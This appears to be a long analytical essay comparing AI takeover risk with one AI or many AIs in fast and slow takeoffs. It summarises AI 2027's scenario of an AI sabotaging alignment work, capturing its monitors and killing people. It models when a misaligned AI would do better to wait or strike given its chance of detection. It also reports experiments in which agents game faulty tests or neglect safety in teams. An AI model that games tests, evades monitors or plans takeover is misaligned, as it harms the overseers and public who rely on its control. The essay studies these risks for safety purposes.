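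Much of this also applies to slower AIs and to groups of AIs. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, Yudkowsky compared building AI to raising a dragon in a city. What people learn from a harmless baby dragon has to work the first time on a dragon that could burn the city down. In his comparison, it makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, or whether there are 100 dragons with 100 different owners. He also gave an example in which two dozen things change once AIs become able to win. Researchers have seen early signs of twelve and imagined another six, which leaves six that nobody prepared for. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* likewise defines the critical moment as the first at which AIs could disempower humanity if they tried, and treats a single AI that could do so alone as only one of four versions.

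Critics in the same discussion accept that such a moment may come, but they do not accept that people would probably fail at it. One of them pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions is dangerous only if it affects how the thing works. A few years with AIs of roughly human level would also improve the odds. Everybody would see how important AI had become, and researchers could study when AIs turn against their developers. They could also use these AIs for alignment research and to guard against stronger ones. One critic guessed that three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely. A review of the book in Lawfare also lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

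This disagreement affects the ranking because, if Yudkowsky is right, all four figures in the table should be close to 100 percent, and the fast single-AI case is hardly worse than the others. MIRI argues strongly that this case is terrible but gives only weak grounds for calling it the worst. Ranking it worst requires agreeing with the critics that extra time or rival AIs would help.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

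*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast takeoff month by month, with two endings. In the race ending, an AI called Agent-4 does most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By autumn 2027 there are signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. It gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its thinking, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity repeatedly detect thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to go back to an older model, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

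Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, each 60 times as fast as a human researcher. It designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. From November, the AIs meant to monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or on its side. Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it makes itself useful instead. It is soon advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control.

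In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building dangerous new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where well-paid workers follow AI instructions to build robot factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs have different goals, but both prefer to avoid a fight. In 2029 they jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, and the public believes this is a peace agreement. By mid-2030 people are in the way of Consensus-1's expanding factories, and it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

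AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. It compares predicting an AI smarter than oneself to predicting a much better player's chess moves, and says the growth in ability during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster. A detailed story can show that the steps fit together, but not that they are likely. The outcome here depends on two votes at a committee meeting. In the other ending, which branches off at that meeting, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo nevertheless called that ending a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for, because the developers have to solve alignment at the last minute.

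OpenBrain also had evidence that something was wrong, but it kept going because it feared losing to China, so some of the danger in this story comes from competition. A developer with no serious rival could have stopped for six months to investigate. The fast single-AI case is most dangerous when the leader is far enough ahead for its AI to overpower everyone, but its managers don't know this and believe they have no time to spare.

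The second superintelligence recognises what Agent-5 is doing, but it is misaligned too and makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of protecting people, so a world with two AIs becomes a world with one. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, which discusses the objection that people could defend themselves with their own AIs, Kokotajlo replied that in this ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops the assumption of one dominant American company because several seemed to be competing for the lead by early 2026. It puts two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain.

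### Experiments take time

Many of the technologies that people fear from a superintelligence, such as new weapons or self-replicating machines, would need physical experiments, which faster thinking does little to speed up. If thinking takes 90 percent of a project's time and testing takes 10 percent, thinking 10,000 times as fast makes the project only about ten times as fast. MIRI accepts the general point, but expects a superintelligence to need fewer tests. Engineers who design space probes already plan carefully and run simulations, because they can't afford many failures. An AI could also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, because experiments with them go faster.

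Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put a limit on what intelligence can add. In this model, a researcher tests one idea after another from a pool in which a fraction u of the ideas are useful. Intelligence is a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b the researcher picks the best useful idea, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that a test is useful is therefore

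b + (1 − b)u.

An ordinary researcher has b = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has b = 0.9. If half of all ideas are useful, the superintelligence makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, because even a random choice is often right. If one idea in a hundred is useful, it makes progress 8.3 times as fast. As useful ideas get rarer, the advantage rises toward a limit of 9, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. In Luuk's simulations, the advantage in this comparison ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

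Even a perfect researcher can't skip the tests that matter. With b = 1, making all the possible discoveries took 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, as it might on a computer, and 902 units when each took 100, as it might in a laboratory. Safeguards also reduced the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary researcher, which fell from 8.6 to 2.8 when some steps in the computer setting needed slow approval.

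The limit of 9 depends on the assumption that ordinary researchers score 0.1, which nobody has measured. If they score 0.01, the limit is 90. Tests in the model also run one at a time, while a rich AI could run thousands at once, and Luuk leaves out discoveries made by reasoning alone. The finding that some tests take a fixed amount of time is more convincing than any particular multiple.

Luuk also argues against takeovers that last between minutes and a couple of weeks, and counts months or years as slow. An AI that became superhuman within six months and then spent another year developing weapons would still belong to the fast single-AI case. People would have that extra year to respond if they knew they needed to.

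A takeover might not need new physical technology. Luuk accepts that tests can be very quick in a purely digital setting, where an AI might gain power by breaking into computer systems. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that lacking bodies would not make a large number of merely human-level AIs less dangerous. It compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, which we would be right to worry about. Luuk proposes putting physical keys and approval by several people between computers and anything that could do great damage. This might work well if people installed these barriers before the takeoff. Once it had started, anyone proposing them would be asking for slower approvals just when everyone wanted to use the new AI.

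### A young superintelligence needs human industry

Building factories could hold an AI back for longer than running experiments. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that once human-level AI exists in data centres, its main difficulty will be a lack of bodies and infrastructure, though he expects the economy to transform very rapidly and overcome this. *AI 2027* notes that a car factory today produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and assumes that a robot economy could double in about a year without human help. A robot economy that started at 1 percent of the size of the human economy would need almost seven years to catch up at that rate, or a little over three if it doubled every six months.

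An AI could do without people before it matched the whole economy, but it would still need chip factories, mines, power stations and robots to repair them all. Even a very clever AI would probably take years to build these. Until then, killing everyone would cut off its own power supply and spare parts. So even after a fast takeoff in the laboratory, an AI might still depend on people for years. This weakens one reason for ranking the fast single-AI case so much worse than the slow one.

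The delay protects people's lives better than it protects their control. In *AI 2027*, two and a half years pass between the last month of human control and the killing, and the AI spends much of that time paying people very well to build its factories. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and cooperative, but just as much reason to hide its real goals until it no longer needs people. Its need for human industry makes it vulnerable only if enough people discover its goals while they can still stop working for it or cut its power.

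### If the one AI is aligned

If there is only one AI, no other AI can make up for the harm it does or spoil the good. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find that people who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner dominance and people who expect it to cause extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. The fast single-AI case therefore has the widest range of outcomes, perhaps including both the best and the worst.

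A single aligned superintelligence could end the race by stopping every other project, so that nobody could later build a misaligned one. It could also prevent wars between states armed with AI. Many AIs might be safer at first but leave some risk every year, and a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to more than 30 percent after 36 years. Somebody who thinks about the next few centuries might therefore prefer a single 30 percent risk that, if all goes well, never returns.

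But even if the AI were perfectly aligned, a few people could use it to rule everyone else, or others could start a war to prevent that. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* says that the mere expectation of such a takeover threatens humanity's survival.

How likely alignment would have to be can be written as a condition. Let p be the chance that the one AI is aligned, t the chance of catastrophe if it is not, and h the chance of catastrophe even if it is, for example through tyranny or a war on the way. Let R be the risk with many AIs. One AI has the lower risk if (1 − p)t + ph is less than R, which means

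p > (t − R) / (t − h).

Suppose that t is 95 percent and h is 10 percent. If many AIs carry a 50 percent risk, one AI is preferable when its chance of being aligned is above 53 percent. If they carry a 30 percent risk, the chance has to be above 76 percent. If they carry only a 10 percent risk, one AI isn't preferable even if it is certain to be aligned, because tyranny and war alone are as dangerous as having many AIs. These thresholds treat all catastrophes as equally bad and all other outcomes as equally good. Anyone who thinks that a good single AI would bring a much better future than many AIs could accept a lower chance of alignment.

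The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because R also depends on how difficult alignment is. If developers can align one AI, they can probably align several. To see the effect, leave out tyranny and war, and suppose that a misaligned AI always causes a catastrophe unless others stop it. Compare one AI with three, each of which has the same independent chance of being aligned:

| Chance that each AI is aligned | Risk with one AI | Risk with three, if two aligned AIs can stop a misaligned one | Risk with three, if one misaligned AI is enough for catastrophe |
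|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 78% |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 94% |

If aligned AIs can stop misaligned ones, one AI is safer than three only if each AI is more likely to be misaligned than aligned. If a single misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do, one AI is safer unless the AIs are certain to be aligned. If all three come from the same training method, so that either all of them are aligned or none is, the risk is the same with three AIs as with one.

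## One AI in a slow takeover

Developers with ten years to align a single AI would probably do better than developers with six months. But something would have to keep everyone else from building a comparable AI during those ten years.

### How one AI could stay without rivals

Governments could agree to allow only one project. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he sees a 25 to 30 percent chance of a good future in which countries make agreements about AI development and enforce them with checks on the hardware. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a project run by several governments that together could control the entire supply chain for advanced chips. Outsiders would then find it very hard to build a competitor. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would renegotiate it after a set number of years. Countries outside it would get large benefits and credible guarantees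 of their sovereignty, because a country that expected to lose its independence might steal the AI or bomb the project.

A government could take over its country's leading developer and ban the others, but its laws don't apply abroad. Other countries might threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until they got a copy of the AI. That would spread power among governments, but the copies would still count as one AI if they shared the same goals.

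A monopoly could also grow out of the market. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes one called "Big AI". In it, progress depends mainly on computing power, and crises over deepfakes push the United States towards restricting freely downloadable models. A few firms consolidate control, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them. Something would still have to reduce those firms to one. In Kastner's (2025) scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a chief executive secretly makes the company's AI loyal to one person, and the AI helps remove competitors through government-ordered mergers.

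Finally, the AI itself might keep other AIs out. *Paths to singleton* (Hoffman, 2016) lists ways to hold back a competing project, including sabotage, bad publicity, hiring away its best researchers and lobbying for regulation. An AI could use all of these, and people might welcome the lobbying. A ban on new AI projects would protect the public from dangerous new AIs, but it would also block any new AI strong enough to expose a misaligned one that already exists.

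The main reason to think this case unlikely is that each of these routes has to work for years. Hoffman says that leaks, diminishing returns and renting help followers catch up when progress is smooth. Renting out a very good AI may be the most profitable way to use it, and a rich competitor could then rent it to help build its own. The leader would also have to grow a great deal in full view of everyone. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output. A company that started at 1 percent and doubled its share every two years would take more than 11 years to reach half.

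If theft, a broken treaty or a new competitor had a 10 percent chance each year of ending the monopoly, the monopoly would survive a six-month takeoff about 95 percent of the time but a ten-year one only 35 percent of the time. The leader might improve its odds by refusing to do AI research for its customers. Or it might do the research but give the customers' AI the leader's goals, much as Agent-4 did with its successor in *AI 2027*, in which case the two companies' systems would still count as one AI.

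One AI is unlikely to remain the only one for a decade by accident. The more plausible scenarios involve a treaty or a government, so inspectors or officials would probably be watching the AI from the start. This would make it harder for the AI to take over unnoticed, but it would also make it easier for whoever controls the officials to misuse the AI.

### What the extra years are good for

The clearest benefit of a slow takeoff is time to act on warnings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and in August the public learned that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. A delay of two or three months would use up much of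 a six-month takeoff, but a ten-year takeoff would still leave plenty of time to investigate and retrain the model, and perhaps even to pass a law.

Developers would also get more attempts to fix the flaws they found. Suppose they train a new model every six months, and each round has a 20 percent chance of finding and removing a particular flaw. They would have a 36 percent chance of removing it within two rounds, and about a 99 percent chance within the 20 rounds that fit in ten years.

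This works only for flaws that developers can detect. If they train away every lapse they notice, they may teach the AI to avoid being noticed, and after 20 rounds of correction it could have an excellent record and the same goals as before. Slow growth therefore helps a great deal against an AI that makes mistakes, but much less if the AI is patient enough to hide its goals.

The AI would also depend on human workers for longer, and their ability to refuse to keep working would give governments something to bargain with. But over the same years, people would come to need the AI.

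### Depending on a single system

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control in this way even if no AI ever plotted against them. Economies and states have served human interests because they could not function without people. As AI replaces people's work, this reason disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less need for its citizens to be productive. Companies that profit from the change can use their money to influence politics and culture, which helps them replace even more people. Anyone who refuses to replace people with AI tends to lose to competitors who do.

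That last step is weaker if there is only one AI. A project without competitors could introduce its AI slowly, and a treaty might require it to. But the firms and armies that used the AI would still compete with each other, and most of them would ask for more of it.

A single AI also makes the dependence harder to reverse. A hospital that distrusts one of five AIs can switch to another, but it has no alternative if one AI runs the hospitals, the electricity grid and the banks. If inspectors found worrying signs in the second year and thought there was a 10 percent chance that the AI was misaligned, turning it off for three months to investigate would be a nuisance. In the ninth year it might cause a depression and kill patients, and few governments would do it on a 10 percent suspicion. The inspectors would need something close to proof, and they would probably need the AI's help to get it.

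In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar also warned that control over political and economic decisions could pass gradually to a small elite, without a coup. One remedy she favours is to give several branches of government access to the best AI, which could stop a president from being the only person with superhuman advice. It would do less to restrain the AI, because the court, the parliament and the president would all consult the same one.

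A monopoly on developing AI doesn't have to produce a single AI, though. In a comment on Hoffman's essay, Jessica Taylor suggested that a group with a large lead could build its system out of many AIs. The group might train some of them separately, with different data and methods, to look for faults in the others. If the AIs really had different goals and didn't collude, this would be a slow takeoff with many AIs rather than one, even if no new company or country had joined the race. A slow takeoff would leave time to try this, but somebody would have to pay for the extra AIs and take their objections seriously.

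### Whether to act, wait or cooperate

An AI that wanted control might do best to wait while people came to depend on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses this kind of decision in a February 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He imagines an employee considering stealing $10 million from her company. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, and if she succeeded, she would have to live abroad under another name. Her choice depends on how satisfied she is with her life now, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure. An AI would similarly weigh its best plan for seizing power against its best peaceful option.

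In a slow takeoff it also has to decide when to act. As an illustration with invented numbers, let control be worth 1 to the AI and failure 0. Its chance of success is 30 percent now and will be 90 percent in five years. Every year that it waits, there is a chance q that people catch it or shut it down. Acting now is worth 0.30, and waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − q)^5.

| Yearly chance of being caught or shut down | Acting now | Waiting five years |
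|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 15% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Waiting is better for the AI as long as the yearly risk is below about 20 percent. The AI cooperates if peaceful cooperation is worth more to it than either alternative. At a yearly risk of 15 percent, for example, it would cooperate if it valued cooperation at anything above 0.40.

These values are also the chances of a takeover. If better detection raises the AI's yearly risk of being caught from 15 to 25 percent, the chance of takeover falls from 40 to 30 percent, but the AI makes its attempt today. Detection therefore works best together with defences against an immediate attack. If those defences cut the AI's present chance of success to 5 percent, and the yearly risk is 25 percent, the AI will cooperate for anything worth more than 0.21.

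Some people doubt that an AI could carry out a plan lasting years, because other AIs would interfere. A newer AI with different goals might take over first, or report the plan to people to earn their trust. If rivals add another 15 percent yearly risk to the 15 percent that comes from people, waiting is worth only 0.18, so the AI acts at once and probably fails. Many misaligned AIs might therefore make several clumsy attempts that put everyone on guard. An AI without rivals has no such reason to hurry, and its first visible attempt could be the one with a 90 percent chance of success.

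The closest thing the AI has to a rival is its own next version. Over five years, its developers would retrain or replace it many times, and any of these changes could give it new goals. The AI therefore has a reason to act early, unless it can influence the training and pass its goals on. Keeping each model away from its successor's training would make waiting less attractive to the AI, and developers would give up a lot by doing so once AI was doing most of the research.

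Cooperation may not last either. Suppose peaceful cooperation is worth 0.5 to the AI, which is enough today if the yearly risk is 15 percent. In five years, when a takeover would have a 90 percent chance of success, attempting one would be worth 0.9. An AI that prefers to cooperate now could change its mind later, and until then it would be hard to tell apart from one that was only waiting. For cooperation to last, either the peaceful option has to improve as the AI gets stronger, or something has to keep the AI's chance of a successful takeover low.

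Carlsmith's distinction between easy and non-easy takeovers explains what changes as that chance rises. A takeover is easy if the AI is extremely likely to succeed and can choose among a wide variety of methods. The AI then has almost no reason to fear failure. Its scruples also matter less, because an AI that refuses to kill can look for a method that doesn't require killing. To have reason to take over, it only has to slightly prefer controlling the world to the best peaceful alternative. In a non-easy takeover, the AI's fears and scruples still matter, and people can work on both its options and its motives, as societies do with crime by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

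Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could reach the point where takeover is easy, especially after a fast takeoff, but thinks people may well be able to prevent this. In the slow single-AI case, takeover would start hard and could gradually become easy, with no other AI growing stronger at the same rate to keep it hard. People would have to notice the approaching danger and stop making the AI stronger, even though each further step looked small and the previous ones had gone well.

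A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, objected that the drawbacks of a takeover can outweigh its benefits even when the takeover is easy. The commenter noted that almost no one else fully shares their values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered them. But people who attack a neighbour have to worry about what the other neighbours will do, while an AI without equals has much less to worry about. The objection is more convincing for an AI that already gets nearly everything it wants, since it would have little to gain from a takeover.

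A slow takeoff improves people's chances against a misaligned AI mainly in the early years, when takeover is hard and people would lose little by turning the AI off. The slow single-AI case is probably less dangerous than the fast one, but how much less depends on whether people act during those years.

### If the one AI is obedient

Even with a perfectly obedient AI, the outcome depends on who gives the orders. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (Forethought newsletter, November 2026), estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and its ranges are wide. It isn't specific to a single AI or a slow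 takeover.

Scenarios in which a head of government takes part make up most of the 23 percent. In the likeliest two, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

A slow takeoff should make that obstacle bigger, because the government has years to notice. But a government that runs the only AI has no higher authority over it. A state monopoly or a treaty project is the arrangement most likely to keep one AI without rivals for a decade, and either would put that AI within reach of the people who account for most of the estimated risk. A project run by several governments is safer in this respect, because the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

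*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why obedient AI would make such a seizure of power easier. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to take part. AI loyal to one person could replace them. A leader could order this openly, or a company head could have the AI build a secret loyalty into its next generation, which would then build it into later ones. Their companion post, *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the country with the most advanced AI first.

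One proposed safeguard is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a hidden loyalty in one does not affect the rest. If there is only one AI, there are no other providers to buy from, so the other safeguards, such as audits and rules against misuse, would have to work without this one.

Autocrats would have a further reason to want such an AI. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that they usually choose subordinates for loyalty rather than talent, since a capable general is also the one best placed to start a coup, which leaves the state badly run. With AI, a ruler could watch subordinates more closely or replace them altogether. Gunitsky begins with a Stanisław Lem story about a paranoid king who has himself extended mechanically into every part of his capital, so that nobody is left to betray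 him. The king's own dreams then plot against him. A ruler who replaced all his officials with one AI would similarly depend entirely on its loyalty.

Rule by a few would also mean that fewer sets of values shaped the future. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes both costs and benefits of having many sets of values. One benefit is that people who care about different things can make deals that satisfy both sides, whereas a small group with total control would not need to make deals with anyone else.

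In a slow takeoff, elections can remove a leader before the AI is strong enough to keep that leader in power permanently, but each new leader inherits a stronger AI. If three leaders in a row each have a 10 percent chance of using it to stay in power, the chance that one of them does is about 27 percent. Forethought's proposal for a temporary arrangement would help only if those in charge at the end of the term were willing to renegotiate.

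## Many AIs in a fast takeoff

When Filan's 20 AIs begin their fast takeoff, none of them can overrule the other 19. Whether they are safer than a single AI depends on how many are misaligned and how many it takes to cause a catastrophe. The aligned AIs might keep the misaligned ones in check, but there are also 20 chances for something to go wrong instead of one.

### When numbers help

Suppose each AI has a 20 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned. Among 20 AIs, four would be misaligned on average, but the spread around that average depends on whether their failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one AI is misaligned is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99 percent, while the chance that a majority are is about 0.06 percent. If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all 20 AIs are misaligned or none is, so both chances are 20 percent, the same as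 the risk from a single AI.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a flaw in methods that all developers use makes every AI misaligned, and that otherwise each AI has an independent chance of about 11 percent of being misaligned. Each AI's overall chance is still 20 percent.

| Misaligned AIs | Independent failures | Partly shared failures | Perfectly correlated failures |
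|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99% | 91% | 20% |
| A majority | 0.06% | 10% | 20% |
| All 20 | about 1 in 100 trillion | 10% | 20% |

If one misaligned AI can kill everyone whatever the others do, 20 AIs that fail independently are about five times as dangerous as one, and it would be safer if they were alike. If misaligned AIs need a majority to prevail, the risk from the 20 is more than 300 times lower than the risk from one, so differences between them make people safer. If any six misaligned AIs are enough for a catastrophe, the risk is about 20 percent, the same as with one AI. It is 37 percent if five are enough and 3 percent if it takes eight. When failures are partly shared, the risk is at least 10 percent however many it takes.

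The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, tentatively conclude that many are safer than one. They imagine that only 10 percent of AIs turn out aligned. A single AI would then have a 10 percent chance of being on people's side. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on people's side, and people could also join coalitions, as small states do. With 20 AIs that fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88 percent, but the expected number is only two. Two AIs might bargain quite well for people, but they could hardly protect people by force from the other 18.

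### Attack and defence

The number of misaligned AIs that people could survive depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Societies mostly cope with criminals because the police are stronger and one criminal can do only so much damage. They wouldn't cope if any criminal could release a disease that killed billions. Attack is also easier in computer security, because an intruder needs only one way in, while the defenders have to find and close them all. But a misaligned AI has to prepare in secret, while the AIs that oppose it can work openly, with people's help and probably with more chips.

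Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the case in which the first AI tries to disable its rivals before they can protect themselves. It succeeds against a rival if

attack time < lead + defence time.

The length of the takeoff cancels out because every AI has to go through it. A fast takeoff can still favour the leading AI, because a bigger advantage in ability shortens the time that AI needs to attack.

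Suppose the 20 AIs begin their takeoffs at equal intervals over 90 days, each just under five days after the last, and that preparing a defence takes 15 days. If preparing an attack takes 60 days, the leader defeats the ten slowest AIs and ten remain, including itself. If an attack takes 30 days, only four remain. If it takes 15 days or less, the leader defeats all the others. So a takeoff that starts with 20 AIs can easily end with a few, or with one.

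The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can, that it can attack everyone at once, and that nobody bargains. An alliance against the leader, or doubt about who the leader is, could change the result. An AI that wrongly believed it was ahead would be taking a large risk by attacking.

The model also concerns AIs defending themselves, which is easier than defending people. An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make and administer billions of doses. Hospitals take weeks to install security updates. In a fast takeoff, the ability to attack people would probably grow faster than people could put defences in place, even if the AIs were soon quite safe from each other.

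### How alike the AIs would be

Twenty may be an overestimate. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three leading AIs, about ten minds get to decide almost everything. Those ten would probably have been trained on much the same text with similar methods, and a fast takeoff would leave little time to make them more different.

Similar AIs can make the same mistake even when each would gain by doing something else. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested 50 agents running on GPT models, each choosing between two roads. After one added sentence warned them that other drivers might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any one agent on the crowded road could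 have saved 69 minutes by switching. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction, though they did not all settle on one road. Using AIs from different companies would therefore help somewhat, but it would not make their errors independent.

Shared errors are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when similar agents all fail together, the failure can look like genuine agreement. If each AI has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a plan, three independent reviewers will all miss it less than 1 percent of the time, while three with the same blind spot will all miss it 20 percent of the time. Reviewers who share the blind spot will approve the plan just as confidently as independent ones would.

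AIs can also become more alike after training, by copying each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running six leading models. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and an agent could always stop and report the problem. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

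Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated anyway. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest only 2 percent.

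An agent's chance of misbehaving rose more than twentyfold when it saw another agent get away with it, which makes it harder to assume that AIs would act independently. AIs that each passed their safety tests alone could still misbehave as a group. However, these agents were not close to taking over anything, and copying a programming trick is very different from joining a coup. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules.

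The experiments also give some support for using a variety of AIs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. A mixed group might therefore include some AIs that won't copy a bad habit or pass it on, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but mostly if they came early, and in a fast takeoff they would often come too late. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted, and 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

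### Whether many AIs could act as one

If the 20 AIs joined forces against people, they would in effect be one AI. Such an alliance is hard to form if the AIs fail independently. About 16 would be aligned, and the misaligned ones would have to deceive them or win them over. Even if all 20 were misaligned, any of them might report the plot to gain people's trust. If each AI had an independent 95 percent chance of keeping the secret, there would be only a 36 percent chance that all 20 kept it.

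In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate perfectly, and disagrees with people who think very rational AIs would manage it because coordination fails mainly through irrationality. Assadi argues that two obstacles remain even for perfectly rational parties. One is private information, since an AI may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing secrets that a rival could use. The other is commitment, because an AI can't easily bind its future self to keep a promise. If two AIs agreed to disempower people and split the world equally, the stronger AI could take the other half once people were disempowered. The weaker AI can foresee this and may refuse to take part.

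Some writers expect AIs to solve both problems by showing each other their source code. Assadi objects that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so the code would not reveal much. But an AI might not need to understand a rival's network to predict what it will do. On AXRP, Filan suggested AIs could run detailed simulations of each other, and Assadi agreed this would be useful. He would like to test a possible business partner in a thousand scenarios to see whether the partner would defraud him. AIs could do this by exchanging copies of themselves.

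Testing a copy of a partner AI would be a powerful tool, but it has weaknesses. The copy might recognise the test and behave well. Handing over the copy would also reveal the partner's abilities, which is the private information it wanted to protect. And the partner may have changed by the time it has to keep its promise. In a fast takeoff, a partner tested in March would be a very different system by June.

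AIs could also build a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. Assadi points out that one party could hide a back door in the bot, and that weaker parties might lack the skill to find it. This is more likely if a fast takeoff has opened large gaps in ability. But if the bot worked, and could punish any of the 20 AIs, it would be the most powerful AI in the world. The AIs would have solved their coordination problem by creating a singleton, much as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.

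Filan thinks it would be a strange coincidence if people had already discovered every great advance in coordination, such as language and trade. Assadi finds this reasonable, but expects that any particular advance would leave out some AIs that still matter. His doubts are a good reason to think perfect unity unlikely, but a weaker reason to doubt a short alliance with one aim, since people have often formed such alliances without much trust.

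Current AIs are often bad at working together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent and eight programmer agents did it, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for two weaker models.

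Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to another agent. Whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84 percent of the difference. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

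On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of all the models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less. The study covers only Claude models, and it doesn't show that stronger AIs are generally worse in teams. But even copies of one model, all working towards the same goal, don't automatically act as a single agent. This could make a conspiracy among AIs clumsier. It could also mean that 20 well-meaning AIs all notice a danger and each assumes another is dealing with it.

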